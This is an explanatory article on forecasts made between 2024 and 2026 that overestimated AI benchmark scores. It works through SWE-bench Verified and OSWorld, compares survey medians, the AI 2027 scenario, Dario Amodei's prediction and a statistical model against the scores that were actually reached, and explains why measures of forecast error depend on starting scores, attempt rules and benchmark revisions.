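# Forecasts from 2024 to 2026 that overestimated AI benchmark progress

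## What counts as overestimating benchmark progress?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. A forecast overestimated progress on a benchmark if it predicted a higher score than the best systems achieved by a given date, or if it gave too early a date for reaching a particular score. Between late 2024 and 2026, survey respondents, prediction-market traders and AI researchers forecast how well the best systems would score on particular benchmarks by particular dates. Their best-known errors were underestimates, but some of their forecasts were overestimates.

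The coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, for which several forecasts were too high, shows how such a test works. It has 500 problems from real Python software projects. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, a model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and edits the code to fix it. Unit tests, short programs that check whether code behaves as it should, then determine whether the fix worked. The model runs inside a harness, the software that gives it tools, takes it through the tasks and records the score.

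A forecaster can be right about a benchmark and wrong about usefulness, or the reverse. METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, checked fixes by AI agents (models that take a series of actions with tools to finish a task). Its *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that project maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the tests. A score of 80% on SWE-bench therefore does not mean that a system can do 80% of a programmer's work.

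### Best scores and resolutions

Most of the forecasts concern the best score, meaning the highest score any system has reached on a benchmark by a given date under stated rules. These rules must specify how many attempts a system gets at each task. Pass@1 is the share of tasks a system solves with one attempt at each. Under best-of-n, the system makes n attempts at each task, and a selector picks which one to submit. The selector may be another model or, in the most generous version, the benchmark's own scoring program.

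Whether a score counts can depend on how it was selected from several attempts. In *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI reported for its o3 model on SWE-bench Verified because they believed it was the best of five attempts. They reasoned that working programmers cannot use the hidden tests to pick the attempt that passes. On RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, they allowed a system's best attempt to be selected with the real scoring program, since the human experts in the comparison could also see their scores. Manifold's *What will be the best normalized score achieved*, a prediction market on the same question, gives the full rules, under which a system may not use more computing power than a human's wages for the same work would buy.

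A resolution is the official outcome used to score a forecast, along with the rules for determining it. That outcome can be lower than what the best systems could have achieved. The RE-Bench question covered all seven problems, but the final figure came from one model, Gemini 3 Pro, on five of them. Epoch AI thought it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have done better if tested. The starting scores given to forecasters can also be too low. On Cybench, a set of problems from professional hacking competitions, the organisers gave respondents a best score of 35%, unaware that a US government institute had already measured 45%.

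### Four kinds of forecast

A survey median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted. A few extreme guesses barely change it, but it doesn't show how confident each respondent was.

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract's price is roughly the event's probability according to traders. Manifold had a market on RE-Bench, a benchmark where 0 is the score of the code a system starts from and 1 is the score of a strong reference solution. In one snapshot, traders gave a 16% chance to a final score below 0.8, 24% to a score from 0.8 to 1.0 and 19% to one from 1.0 to 1.2. Those prices imply a median of about 1.1, which was also the median answer in the survey that the market copied.

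A named expert's forecast is the easiest kind to hold someone to, and it often includes a range. Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting, published her forecasts for 2026 on the blog Planned Obsolescence. One was about the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that a model completes half the time. She expected the longest 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks to be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of less than 15 hours.

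Cotra also used a fitted trend, which extends a line or curve through past scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks into a single number, stood at 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169. That value implied a score of about 85% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, but she used her judgment and guessed 80%, because progress usually slows as scores approach the maximum.

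### The AI 2025 survey

Much of the evidence comes from the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey*, which the website AI Digest kept open to the public from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. People were then arguing over whether AI scaling had hit a wall, and AI Digest invited readers to record their expectations before the outcome was known. Respondents forecast the best score at the end of 2025 on five benchmarks: RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified, Cybench, FrontierMath and OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks. Other questions covered AI companies' revenue, OpenAI's own risk ratings and public concern. Each benchmark question included the current best score and, where one existed, a human score for comparison.

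After filtering, the organisers had 421 respondents. All questions were optional, and 378 people answered the one on SWE-bench Verified and 352 the one on OSWorld. Respondents could also add an 80% range, which they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. Far fewer did, and each benchmark received between 127 and 149 valid ranges.

AI Digest recruited respondents through its Twitter account, its mailing list and its staff's networks, so they were not a sample of AI researchers in general. Some may have come because researchers they followed had shared their own forecasts. In *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Jonas_ (2025) asked readers to pass the survey on to AI "public intellectuals or discourse influencers". According to Epoch AI's analysis, 73% of respondents claimed some professional or academic experience in AI, and four in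 five of those had five years or less, which leaves roughly 15% of all respondents with more.

Half of the respondents thought that high-level machine intelligence would exist by 2030, and 90% thought it would by 2040. The question defined this as AI that can do every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome for humanity above 10%. Epoch AI's analyst said the respondents were probably more bullish about near-term progress than almost anyone else. Those who expected machine intelligence sooner also tended to give higher benchmark forecasts, so a median that was too high may reflect who answered as much as how hard the benchmark was to predict.

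The survey was still open when OpenAI announced o3, which scored much higher on some of these benchmarks. The published medians therefore combine forecasts from people who had seen those scores with forecasts from people who had not.

### AI 2027, a scenario faster than its authors' medians

The other main source is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a story about the development of AI from mid-2025 through an explosion of capabilities in 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025. In its notes, *AI 2027* predicted that agents would score 65% on OSWorld and 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and that the leading model would reach 80% on OSWorld, 85% on Cybench and 1.3 on RE-Bench in early 2026.

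The AI 2027 authors believed that things would go this fast only in the sense that 2027 was the single year they thought most likely. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes this modal year from the median, the date by which they saw a 50% chance. For AGI, by which they mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had a median of 2028 in April 2025, and his co-author Eli Lifland had a median of 2031.

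A forecast's mode can be well before its median because AGI could arrive decades later than expected but only a few years earlier. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes prediction market forecasts for AGI at the time that also had this shape, with peaks around the end of 2027 and medians in 2031.

The gap also arose because Kokotajlo's median moved later while the team was writing. Lifland explained in episode 50 of AXRP (2026), a podcast on AI risk research, that the story's dates matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began, and that changing them would have taken a lot of work.

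Readers have argued that the method itself makes a scenario move too fast. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), a blog post that compared the scenario with events, pointed out that a scenario in which every step takes its most likely time will finish too early on average. A step can take far longer than its most likely time, but it can't take less than zero time. Suppose each of ten steps has a 60% chance of taking one month and a 40% chance of taking four. Using the most likely time for each step gives a total of ten months, but the average total is 22. One of the scenario's authors replied that they had only partly worked this way, and had also tried to keep the whole course of events plausible, which meant including some developments that were unlikely in any given month.

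The caveat about modes and medians concerns the arrival of very advanced AI, so it does little to excuse a benchmark prediction for 2025 that was too high. The online edition of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* calls the part up to the end of 2026 "substantially more grounded" than the rest, and says that this part relies heavily on straight-line extrapolation of computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Its notes introduce the mid-2025 figures with the words "we forecast". But these figures are single numbers without ranges, and the authors chose them to fit a fast story. If the actual score was lower, the published figure was too high, but this is weaker evidence that the authors' own median for that score was too high.

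### Four ways to measure a miss

In a hypothetical example, the best score on a benchmark is 40% in January. A forecaster predicts that it will be 80% at the end of December, but it turns out to be 70%.

The simplest measure is the error in percentage points, which is 10 in this example, but it ignores how much progress the forecaster expected. The gain ratio accounts for this by dividing the actual rise by the forecast rise, both measured from the same starting score. A ratio below 1 means the forecast was an overestimate. Here the score rose by 30 points against a forecast rise of 40, so the gain ratio is 0.75.

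Both measures treat every point as equal, though points near the ceiling are usually harder to gain. A system that goes from 40% to 50% removes one in six of its failures. To go from 80% to 90%, it must remove half of them, and the tasks still unsolved by then are mostly the hardest ones. The log-odds scale allows for this by replacing a score p with ln(p / (1 − p)). On that scale, 40% becomes −0.41, 70% becomes 0.85 and 80% becomes 1.39. The actual rise is 1.25 and the forecast rise is 1.79, which gives a gain ratio of about 0.70. The forecast was therefore slightly worse than the plain ratio suggests, because the missing 10 points were harder to gain than the earlier ones.

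A gain ratio is accurate only if its starting score is. If someone had already reached 50% in January without the forecaster knowing, the error would still be 10 points, but the ratio would drop to 0.67. Small errors also change the ratio a lot when the forecast rise is small. For example, a two-point overestimate on a forecast rise of four points gives a ratio of 0.5.

The AI Futures Project uses a related figure, the pace of progress relative to its AI 2027 scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) puts it at roughly 65%. This figure averages benchmarks with revenue, computing power and other quantities, so it is not a gain ratio for benchmarks. The group's later *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, partly because of new evidence, but the group had also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions from the count.

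Delay is the time between the date forecast for a score and the date a system reached it. If the invented benchmark gets to 80% at the end of March, the delay is three months. Whether that is long depends on how far ahead the forecaster was looking. *Checking in on AI-2027* judged the scenario's mid-2025 scores to be about a month late and called this remarkably accurate. A commenter objected that the forecast looked only about four months ahead, so a month's delay meant progress was 20–25% slower than projected. Readers also disagreed over which day "mid-2025" ends on. For SWE-bench Verified, at least, only the timing is still in dispute, because Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a best score of 97% on 1 September 2026, well above what either the survey median or the scenario had forecast for 2025.

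The last measure is where the outcome falls relative to the forecaster's stated range. Suppose the invented forecaster had given an 80% confidence range of 60% to 90%. The result of 70% is below her median but well within that range. If she had given the same median with a range of 75% to 85%, the result would have fallen outside her range and shown overconfidence.

### Why one miss says little about bias

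A forecaster's median is the value they think the outcome is equally likely to fall above or below, so even someone with perfect judgment would overestimate about half the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the survey median was about seven points too high, but 87% of the valid 80% ranges contained the result. Cotra, who says she overestimated nearly every benchmark in the survey, finished third among its respondents.

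When forecasts are near a benchmark's ceiling, large misses will almost all be overestimates, even if the forecasters aren't biased in that direction. A forecast of 88% can be at most 12 points too low, but it can be 20 or 30 points too high.

Several forecasts that were too high in the same year are weaker evidence of overestimation than the same number of independent misses. If five median forecasts were sound and the outcomes independent, there would be a 1 in 32 chance of all five being too high. But scores on the survey's five benchmarks tend to rise together, since a better model usually does better on all of them, so one slow year could make every forecast too high. The survey's five forecasts were not all too high, and AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the survey's aggregate forecast as about right on benchmarks.

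Cotra's record also shows how quickly a forecaster can go from overestimating progress to underestimating it. Her benchmark forecasts for 2025 were mostly too high. In January 2026 she forecast a 24-hour time horizon for the end of that year, but she wrote in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) that by early March this already looked clearly too conservative.

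## Why did forecasts for the coding test SWE-bench Verified come out too high?

SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of overestimation. Between late 2024 and April 2025, an AI company's chief executive, a public survey, a statistical model and the AI 2027 scenario each forecast the best score for a date in the following year or so. All four forecasts were 6 to 11 percentage points too high. They used different methods but weren't independent, because the forecasters had all seen the same rapid rise in scores in 2024.

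### How the test works

Each of the 500 problems comes from an issue on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. An issue is a public report of a fault or missing feature, and these issues come from 12 open-source Python projects. One concerned the web framework Django, which accepted usernames ending in a line break. The fix was to correct the pattern that usernames must match. Epoch AI describes the benchmark as mainly a test of fixing simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

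OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each problem has two sets of unit tests. One set fails on the original code and passes once the fault is fixed. The other set, called regression tests, passes on the original code and must still pass afterwards, which catches fixes that break something else. The model never sees the tests and gets credit only if all of them pass.

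SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so each is worth 0.2 percentage points. The survey's forecast of 88% corresponds to 440 solved problems, and the actual score of 80.9% corresponds to about 405. The forecast was therefore too high by about seven points, or 35 problems.

### Four forecasts and their outcomes

The earliest forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In a late-2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), he noted that the best score had risen from 3% or 4% to about 50% in ten months, and guessed that it would "probably be at 90%" in another year. Later in the interview, he said he expected at least 90% in another ten months. He attached caveats to both remarks and complained that people would crop them out.

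The best score was about 75% in August 2025 and 80.9% at the end of the year. The one-year version of Amodei's forecast has a gain ratio of 0.77, measured from 50%. Extending the trend in a straight line would have given 100% in under eleven months. Amodei said that gains would soon slow because a score can't exceed 100%, but he allowed for too little slowing.

The AI 2025 survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the actual score was 80.9%. Some of the best forecasters also predicted too high a score. Jonas Vollmer, who works at the AI Futures Project, came tenth out of 413 forecasters overall, but he did worst relative to the others on SWE-bench Verified because he predicted too much progress.

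Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, used a statistical model with two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. An Elo rating is a measure of strength computed from head-to-head contests, and here the contests came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The second step predicts the benchmark score from the rating:

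rating = a + b × date

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(c + d × rating)))

The second formula is an S-curve, which flattens as the score nears 100%. Together, the two formulas make the log-odds of the score rise linearly over time, so the method already accounts for the last points being harder to gain.

The researchers made two versions of the forecast. The first used only results from their own simple harness, with which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems. The second also used the best results from public leaderboards, where the same model had scored 62.2% with a more elaborate harness. For January 2026, the first forecast was 54% and the second was 87%, although the paper's introduction gives the second as 85%. The best score that month was still 80.9%.

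The six-point miss was smaller than the method's typical error of 9.5 points for leading models, which Pimpale and colleagues found by testing it on past scores from six other benchmarks. They had warned that the forecast might instead be too low, because the method took no account of reasoning models, which use extra computing power to work through a problem before answering.

That warning fits the simple version better. In Epoch AI's own runs, a Claude model released on 5 February 2026 scored 79%, far above the forecast of 54%. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI's harness, though also a simple loop, is a different one with different limits. But it suggests that by 2026 strong models needed much less help from elaborate software than a year earlier. The paper had in effect projected that a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate harnesses would remain.

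AI 2027 had the largest miss of the four. It forecast 85% by mid-2025, and the best score by then was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project called progress on this benchmark "surprisingly slow". The project interpreted "mid-2025" generously. One of the scenario's authors said it meant the end of August, and admitted that the text had never made this clear, in a reply to *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025), a blog post that checked the forecast that July. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 74.9% that summer, but OpenAI ran it on only 477 of the 500 problems, and counting it would barely change the miss.

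### The starting score changes the size of the miss

The errors in percentage points are not in dispute, but the gain ratios depend heavily on where the forecaster is supposed to have started.

| Forecast | Starting score | Where the starting score comes from | Gain ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2025 survey, 88% | 55% | Best score when the survey opened | 0.78 |
| AI 2025 survey, 88% | 62% | Best one-attempt score at the end of December 2024 | 0.73 |
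| AI 2025 survey, 88% | 71.7% | OpenAI's reported score for o3 | 0.56 |
| AI 2027, 85% | 62.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt | 0.54 |
| AI 2027, 85% | 65% | Top of the public leaderboard, March 2025 | 0.48 |
| AI 2027, 85% | 70.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, choosing among several attempts | 0.29 |
| AI 2027, 85% | 72% | The AI Futures Project's own starting point | 0.19 |

No single starting score is right for everyone who answered the survey. Some respondents gave o3's 71.7% as the reason for their forecasts, but Binksmith and colleagues left that figure out because it was a best-of-five score. Counting single attempts only, the best score rose from 55% to 62% during December 2024 and had reached only 70% by May 2025. Epoch AI noted that the organisers updated the survey's reference scores only some weeks after it opened, which is probably why other respondents reasoned from 55%.

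A starting score that was too high may explain much of the survey's miss. A respondent who started from 71.7% and answered 88% expected a rise of about 16 points. The same rise from 62% would have given a forecast of 78%, slightly below the actual result. An equal rise in log-odds would have given between 82% and 83%, slightly above it. This is only suggestive, because someone who believed the starting score was 62% might also have expected a larger rise.

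The ratio of 0.19 for AI 2027 probably makes that forecast look worse than it was. The AI Futures Project didn't explain its starting score of 72%, but it is very close to o3's 71.7%. If it came from there, the calculation compares a best-of-five score at the start with a one-attempt score at the end, which understates the real progress. Using one-attempt scores throughout gives a ratio of about 0.54. One commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* noted that Claude Sonnet 4 reached 80.2% by choosing among several attempts. Compared with the 70.3% that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored in a similar way, this gives a ratio of 0.67. Consistent comparisons therefore show progress at between half and two-thirds of the forecast rate.

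### Why forecasters expected more

A few dozen survey respondents explained their answers, and Epoch AI's analyst found three main arguments for high scores. Some respondents thought that coding problems were especially well suited to reasoning models. Amodei had argued similarly about programming in general, saying that a model can run its code, look at the result and try again, both in training and in use. This was a good reason to expect fast progress in 2025, because reasoning models had only just appeared.

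Other respondents pointed out that AI companies were working hard to raise this score. Anthropic often put it first when announcing a model, and some people's jobs consisted of improving it. But companies had already been competing on the benchmark in 2024, so the trend that respondents were extending included the effect of that work. The work would have justified a forecast above the trend only if companies had increased it further.

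The remaining argument was that scores tend to rise quickly once a benchmark is on the steep part of its S-curve. Respondents who took 72% as the starting score concluded that the best systems would reach around 90%, near the ceiling, within a year. But a typical S-curve is steepest at 50%. Its slope falls to about four-fifths of the maximum at 72% and about two-fifths at 88%. The argument is therefore stronger for a large rise from 55% than for one from 72%.

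The analyst thought all three arguments were broadly right and found it "slightly puzzling" that scores didn't get closer to 90%. Faulty problems seemed an unlikely explanation, since Epoch AI had estimated that they made up only 5–10% of the benchmark. The analyst suggested that models might still fall short on some problems, or that the result might be due to chance. The analyst also suggested that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much because of this miss.

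Together, the models that Epoch AI had run on SWE-bench Verified had solved 87% of its problems. To reach the median forecast of 88%, a single system would have had to solve more problems, with one attempt at each, than all of those models combined. Companies sometimes get higher scores than Epoch AI does with the same model, so 87% wasn't a hard limit. But a sizeable group of problems still seemed to be beyond nearly every model at the end of 2025.

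### When the scores arrived

The best score was still 80.9% when OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark on 23 February 2026, citing faulty tests and models that had seen the problems in training. Six weeks later, on 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in *Project Glasswing* (2026) and gave the model only to selected organisations for security work. Its score of 93.9%, listed in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later models, took the best result past both 85% and 90%.

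Generally available models took a little longer. Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April with a score of 87.6%, according to van Weelie's *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.7* (2026). Epoch AI measured only 83% in its own runs, so April counts as the date for reaching 85% only if we accept the developer's figure. In June, Claude Fable 5 became the first generally available model to pass 90%. Its score of 95% is an average over five runs, so it doesn't come from picking the best attempt at each problem.

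| Forecast | Date forecast | Delay until any model reached it | Delay until a generally available model reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, 85% | End of August 2025 | 7 months | 7½ months |
| Pimpale and colleagues, 87% | Start of January 2026 | 3 months | 3½ months |
| AI 2025 survey, 88% | End of December 2025 | 3 months | At most 5 months |
| Amodei, 90% | About a year after late 2024 | About 5 months | About 7 months |

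Pimpale and colleagues also forecast when the top score would reach 90%. Their central estimate of around March 2026 was about a month too early, with a 95% range from October 2025 to September 2027.

Relative to the time each forecast allowed, AI 2027's was much worse than the survey's, even though their errors in points are only about three apart. AI 2027 came out on 3 April 2025 and allowed five months for the best score to reach 85%. Reaching that score took just over twelve months, about two and a half times as long. Survey respondents who answered as the survey closed were looking a little over eleven months ahead, and the score they expected took about 14 and a half months, or 30% longer.

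### A slow second half of 2025

AI 2027's forecast of 85% was roughly what straight-line extrapolation from the scores of Claude Sonnet models gave at the time. A commenter on *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* listed the scores of successive models, with one attempt per problem: 33.4% in June 2024, 49.0% in October, 62.3% in February 2025 and 72.7% in May. They rose in an almost straight line, by about 3.5 points a month, and the commenter extended it to 83% at the end of August. Extending the line from only the first three scores, which were those available in April 2025, would have given 84%.

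An S-curve fits the same four scores about equally well, since their log-odds rose by a steady 0.15 a month. Extending it at that pace gives about 81% at the end of August 2025 and 88% at the end of December, which matches the survey's median. By this estimate, about four points of AI 2027's miss came from using a straight line instead of the S-curve. The rest of its miss, and all of the survey's, came from progress being slower than the curve projected. Between May and December 2025, the log-odds of the best score rose at less than half the earlier pace.

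The curve also gives about 93% for early April 2026, close to Mythos Preview's score of 93.9%. A fit to four scores from one company is weak evidence, and some of the later gain may have come from models seeing the problems in training. Still, forecasters seem to have had the longer trend about right and missed a slow stretch within it. That would support the analyst's suggestion of chance, because the best score changes only when a company announces a better model. Anthropic's February 2026 release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 80.8% and did not raise the record, but its next major announcement, Mythos Preview, raised it by 13 points. If Mythos Preview had appeared 14 weeks earlier with the same score, the survey's median would have been about six points too low.

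## Did computer-use agents improve more slowly than forecast?

On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks on a desktop computer, forecasters erred in both directions. AI 2027 predicted a score of 65% by mid-2025, meaning the end of August, but the best official score by then was 60.8%. The AI 2025 survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 60%, and the result was 72.6%, a larger error in points than the survey's overestimate of SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027's error is harder to measure because the benchmark's makers revised OSWorld between the forecast and the outcome.

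### How OSWorld works

XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released OSWorld in April 2024. It tests computer-use agents, which operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. OSWorld has 369 tasks, but most evaluations leave out the eight that need Google Drive and use the other 361. According to XLANG Lab's *OSWorld* website, the Google Drive tasks can go wrong before the agent starts.

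Each task starts on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, running Ubuntu Linux. In one example from Epoch AI's review of the benchmark, a presentation is open and the agent is told to duplicate the last two slides. The agent receives the state of the screen and replies with short pieces of code that move the mouse or press keys. Once it stops, a script compares the machine's final state with a target state, so the agent can reach the target by any route. About 8% of the tasks are impossible by design, and an agent passes those by reporting that they can't be done.

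The median task needs six actions, such as clicks or text entries, and only 12% of tasks need more than 20. College students who tried the tasks took about two minutes on the median one. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, compared with 12.24% for the best AI system at the time, according to systems-analysis.ru. The original paper doesn't analyse why the students failed the rest. Epoch AI assumes the causes were a mix of unclear instructions, faulty tasks and low motivation, so the human score isn't an upper limit for AI systems.

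### One forecast too high, one too low

Over the survey's period, the best score rose by about 3.7 points a month, faster than the survey's median forecast but slower than AI 2027 predicted. The survey gave respondents a starting score of 24.5%, and their median forecast of 60% implied a rise of about 2.7 points a month over 13 months. By April 2025, when AI 2027 came out, OpenAI's agent Operator had reached 38%, so AI 2027's forecast of 65% implied a rise of 27 points in five months, or 5.4 a month. The best score passed 60% on 4 August 2025, almost five months earlier than the survey's median forecast, and 65% on 4 October, five weeks later than AI 2027 predicted.

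These dates come from Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which copies the results that XLANG Lab has checked. They make AI 2027's forecast look more accurate than the early assessments did. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* found a best score of 45.2% in mid-July, 20 points short of the forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027* considered the forecast nearly met on 29 September, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out with a score of about 61%. But an agent called CoACT-1 had scored almost as much eight weeks earlier.

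CoACT-1 is an elaborate harness around existing models. Such harnesses greatly raised scores in 2025. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored 23.0% on its own and 53.1% inside a harness called GTA1. The size of each forecast's error depends on which systems are counted and whether an agent may attempt each task several times. The scores below all come from the official list.

| What counts | Best score, end of August 2025 | Best score, end of December 2025 |
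|---|---|---|
| One model working only through the screen, one attempt per task | 43.9% | 62.9% |
| Any agent, one attempt per task | 60.8% | 67.1% |
| Any agent, any number of attempts | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| *Forecast* | *65% (AI 2027)* | *60% (AI 2025 survey)* |

AI 2027 was too high under every rule, and the survey was too low under every rule. For AI 2027, 60.8% seems the fairer outcome to use, because the scenario forecast what "agents" would score and didn't exclude elaborate harnesses. It could also be judged by the strictest rule, which would make the miss 21 points, because it compared its 65% with Operator, a single model. Measured from Operator's 38%, the 60.8% outcome gives a gain ratio of 0.84, which is better than the roughly 65% that the AI Futures Project gave for the scenario as a whole.

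### The best-of-10 results

Simular's Agent S3, a harness running GPT-5, took the record past 65% in October, scoring 69.9% with ten attempts per task. With one attempt per task, it averaged 62.6%. The extra attempts added about seven points but did not make any individual attempt more reliable.

No agent on the official list passed 65% with one attempt per task until 11 December. Reaching that score took 23% longer than AI 2027 forecast if the October result is counted, and about two-thirds longer if only single-attempt results are counted.

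The survey's outcome, 72.6%, was also a best-of-10 score. It came from Agent S3 running Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and the version with one attempt per task averaged 66.0%. AI Digest's rules, which Manifold copied for a market on the same question, accepted any method that would be realistic to deploy. Under those rules, the survey median has a gain ratio of 1.35. If we count only single attempts, the best score is 67.1% and the ratio is 1.20, so the median was still a clear underestimate.

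Epoch AI first reported the result as 66.3% and corrected it to 72.6% after publishing its analysis. For some forecasters, the correction turned an overestimate into an underestimate. By June 2025, 11 people had answered *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* (2024) on the forecasting site Metaculus. Their median was 72.3%, and the middle half of their combined forecast ran from 62.9% to 82.3%. The latest Metaculus estimate, from 12 people, is 71.9%, which is almost six points above the original figure but slightly below the corrected one. These forecasters had an advantage over the survey's respondents because by June they knew how the first half of the year had gone.

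In a much smaller version of the Manifold market, traders gave the highest probability, 24%, to an outcome of 80–90%, which was too high. But prices were still spread across every range when the market closed on 12 February, and together they imply a median of about 73%, which was almost exactly right.

### Why the survey's respondents expected less

Respondents disagreed about what made OSWorld hard. According to Epoch AI's analysis of their comments, those with high forecasts thought the tasks were engineering problems that researchers would solve with more time and effort. Those with low forecasts thought the tasks required an agent to understand images of the screen well, which language models were bad at.

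Epoch AI's analyst thought the argument about images was overstated, because an agent can do much of OSWorld with little use of the graphical interface. In its review, Epoch AI estimated that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal, a window for typed commands, and that in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with commands or Python scripts. One task is to fill every blank cell in part of a spreadsheet with the value above it. A person would do this in the spreadsheet program, but an agent can write a few lines of code that edit the file. CoACT-1 and Agent S3 could both run code this way. Few people seem to have known about this shortcut when the survey was open, so the low forecasts were reasonable at the time.

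The shortcut can't be the whole explanation. The best single-attempt result of 2025, 67.1%, came from an agent with no coding tool, according to the official list. Some models without a coding tool still install Python packages to edit spreadsheets. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 do this but didn't measure how often it happens.

### The July 2025 revision

On 28 July 2025, between AI 2027's publication and its target date, XLANG Lab replaced OSWorld with a corrected version, OSWorld-Verified. According to XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025), a team of roughly ten people spent about two months fixing some 300 problems that AI companies and other users had reported.

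Many of the problems came from the live internet. Shopping sites had started blocking automated visitors, and pages had changed so that the checking scripts no longer accepted a correct answer. One task required a download button that the website had removed. Other faults were in the checks. When a task asked for double spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document, an agent could reasonably change the blank line between them or leave it alone, and XLANG Lab decided that both should pass. Some tasks went wrong at the start because a program hadn't finished loading when the set-up commands arrived.

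XLANG Lab says that the July revision mostly altered the checks and reworded tasks only where necessary, to keep scores continuous, but Epoch AI found that it changed most of the task instructions too. The lab has kept editing and changed another 10% of the instructions within months, which Epoch AI calls highly unusual for a benchmark of this type. Fixing a task that no agent could pass raises scores even though the agents are no better.

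### Can scores from before and after be compared?

AI 2027's forecast was for the original OSWorld, but the official results since August 2025 are for the revised version. *Checking in on AI-2027* at first compared the two without noting the difference. A commenter objected that the revised version was much easier, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored 28% on the original and 35.8% on the revision. The commenter estimated that the best score on the original in early October was perhaps 55.6%, which would have been well below the forecast. That estimate appears to come from subtracting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 7.8-point gain from the 63.4% that GTA1 with GPT-5 scored on the revised version.

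The post's author replied that Operator's score had instead fallen, from 38% to 31%, and that skilled people scored around 70% on both versions. The commenter then withdrew the claim that progress had obviously been slower than forecast.

Operator's drop in score is good evidence for that reply, because it shows that the revision didn't make everything easier. The test conditions had also changed, since Operator had up to 200 steps per task when it got its original score and at most 100 in the new tests. The author thought this made no difference, because Operator did about as well with 50 steps as with 100. Human performance isn't evidence for the reply, because nobody had measured it again. The figure of about 72% in XLANG Lab's announcement comes from the original study.

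The leading agents matter more for the forecast than Claude 3.7 Sonnet or Operator. The best score on the original benchmark was 45.2% in mid-July. Two weeks later, GTA1 with o3 scored 53.1% in the first official results on the revised version. Some of that eight-point jump probably came from the revision. If all of it did, CoACT-1's 60.8% would be equivalent to about 53% on the original benchmark, and AI 2027's gain ratio would fall from 0.84 to 0.55. Subtracting the same eight points would lower the survey's outcome from 72.6% to about 65%, still above the median forecast of 60%. AI 2027's forecast was therefore too high and the survey's too low with or without the adjustment, but AI 2027's error could be anywhere from 4 to 12 points.

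### Faults that remain

The revision didn't remove all the faults. Epoch AI judged that about 10% of the tasks had serious errors, a rate it considers normal for AI benchmarks. About 10%, including some of the same tasks, depend on live websites and can become harder or impossible when a site changes. In one task, the agent must find the cheapest hotel in New York for the following weekend. The scoring script reads the answer from an exact position in the code of TripAdvisor's page, so no agent can pass if TripAdvisor redesigns the page.

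Some task instructions are also unclear. One task asks the agent to align "the first textbox" on several slides. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether this meant moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and one thought the task was too ambiguous to be fair. An agent that can use the software well may still fail such tasks by guessing wrong.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) checked recorded runs that benchmarks had marked as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed and a sample of the rest. Of the 57 OSWorld-Verified runs marked as failures, eight had completed the task and two were on broken tasks, such as reporting the battery level of a machine with no battery. The failure verdict was therefore wrong for 17.5% of these runs.

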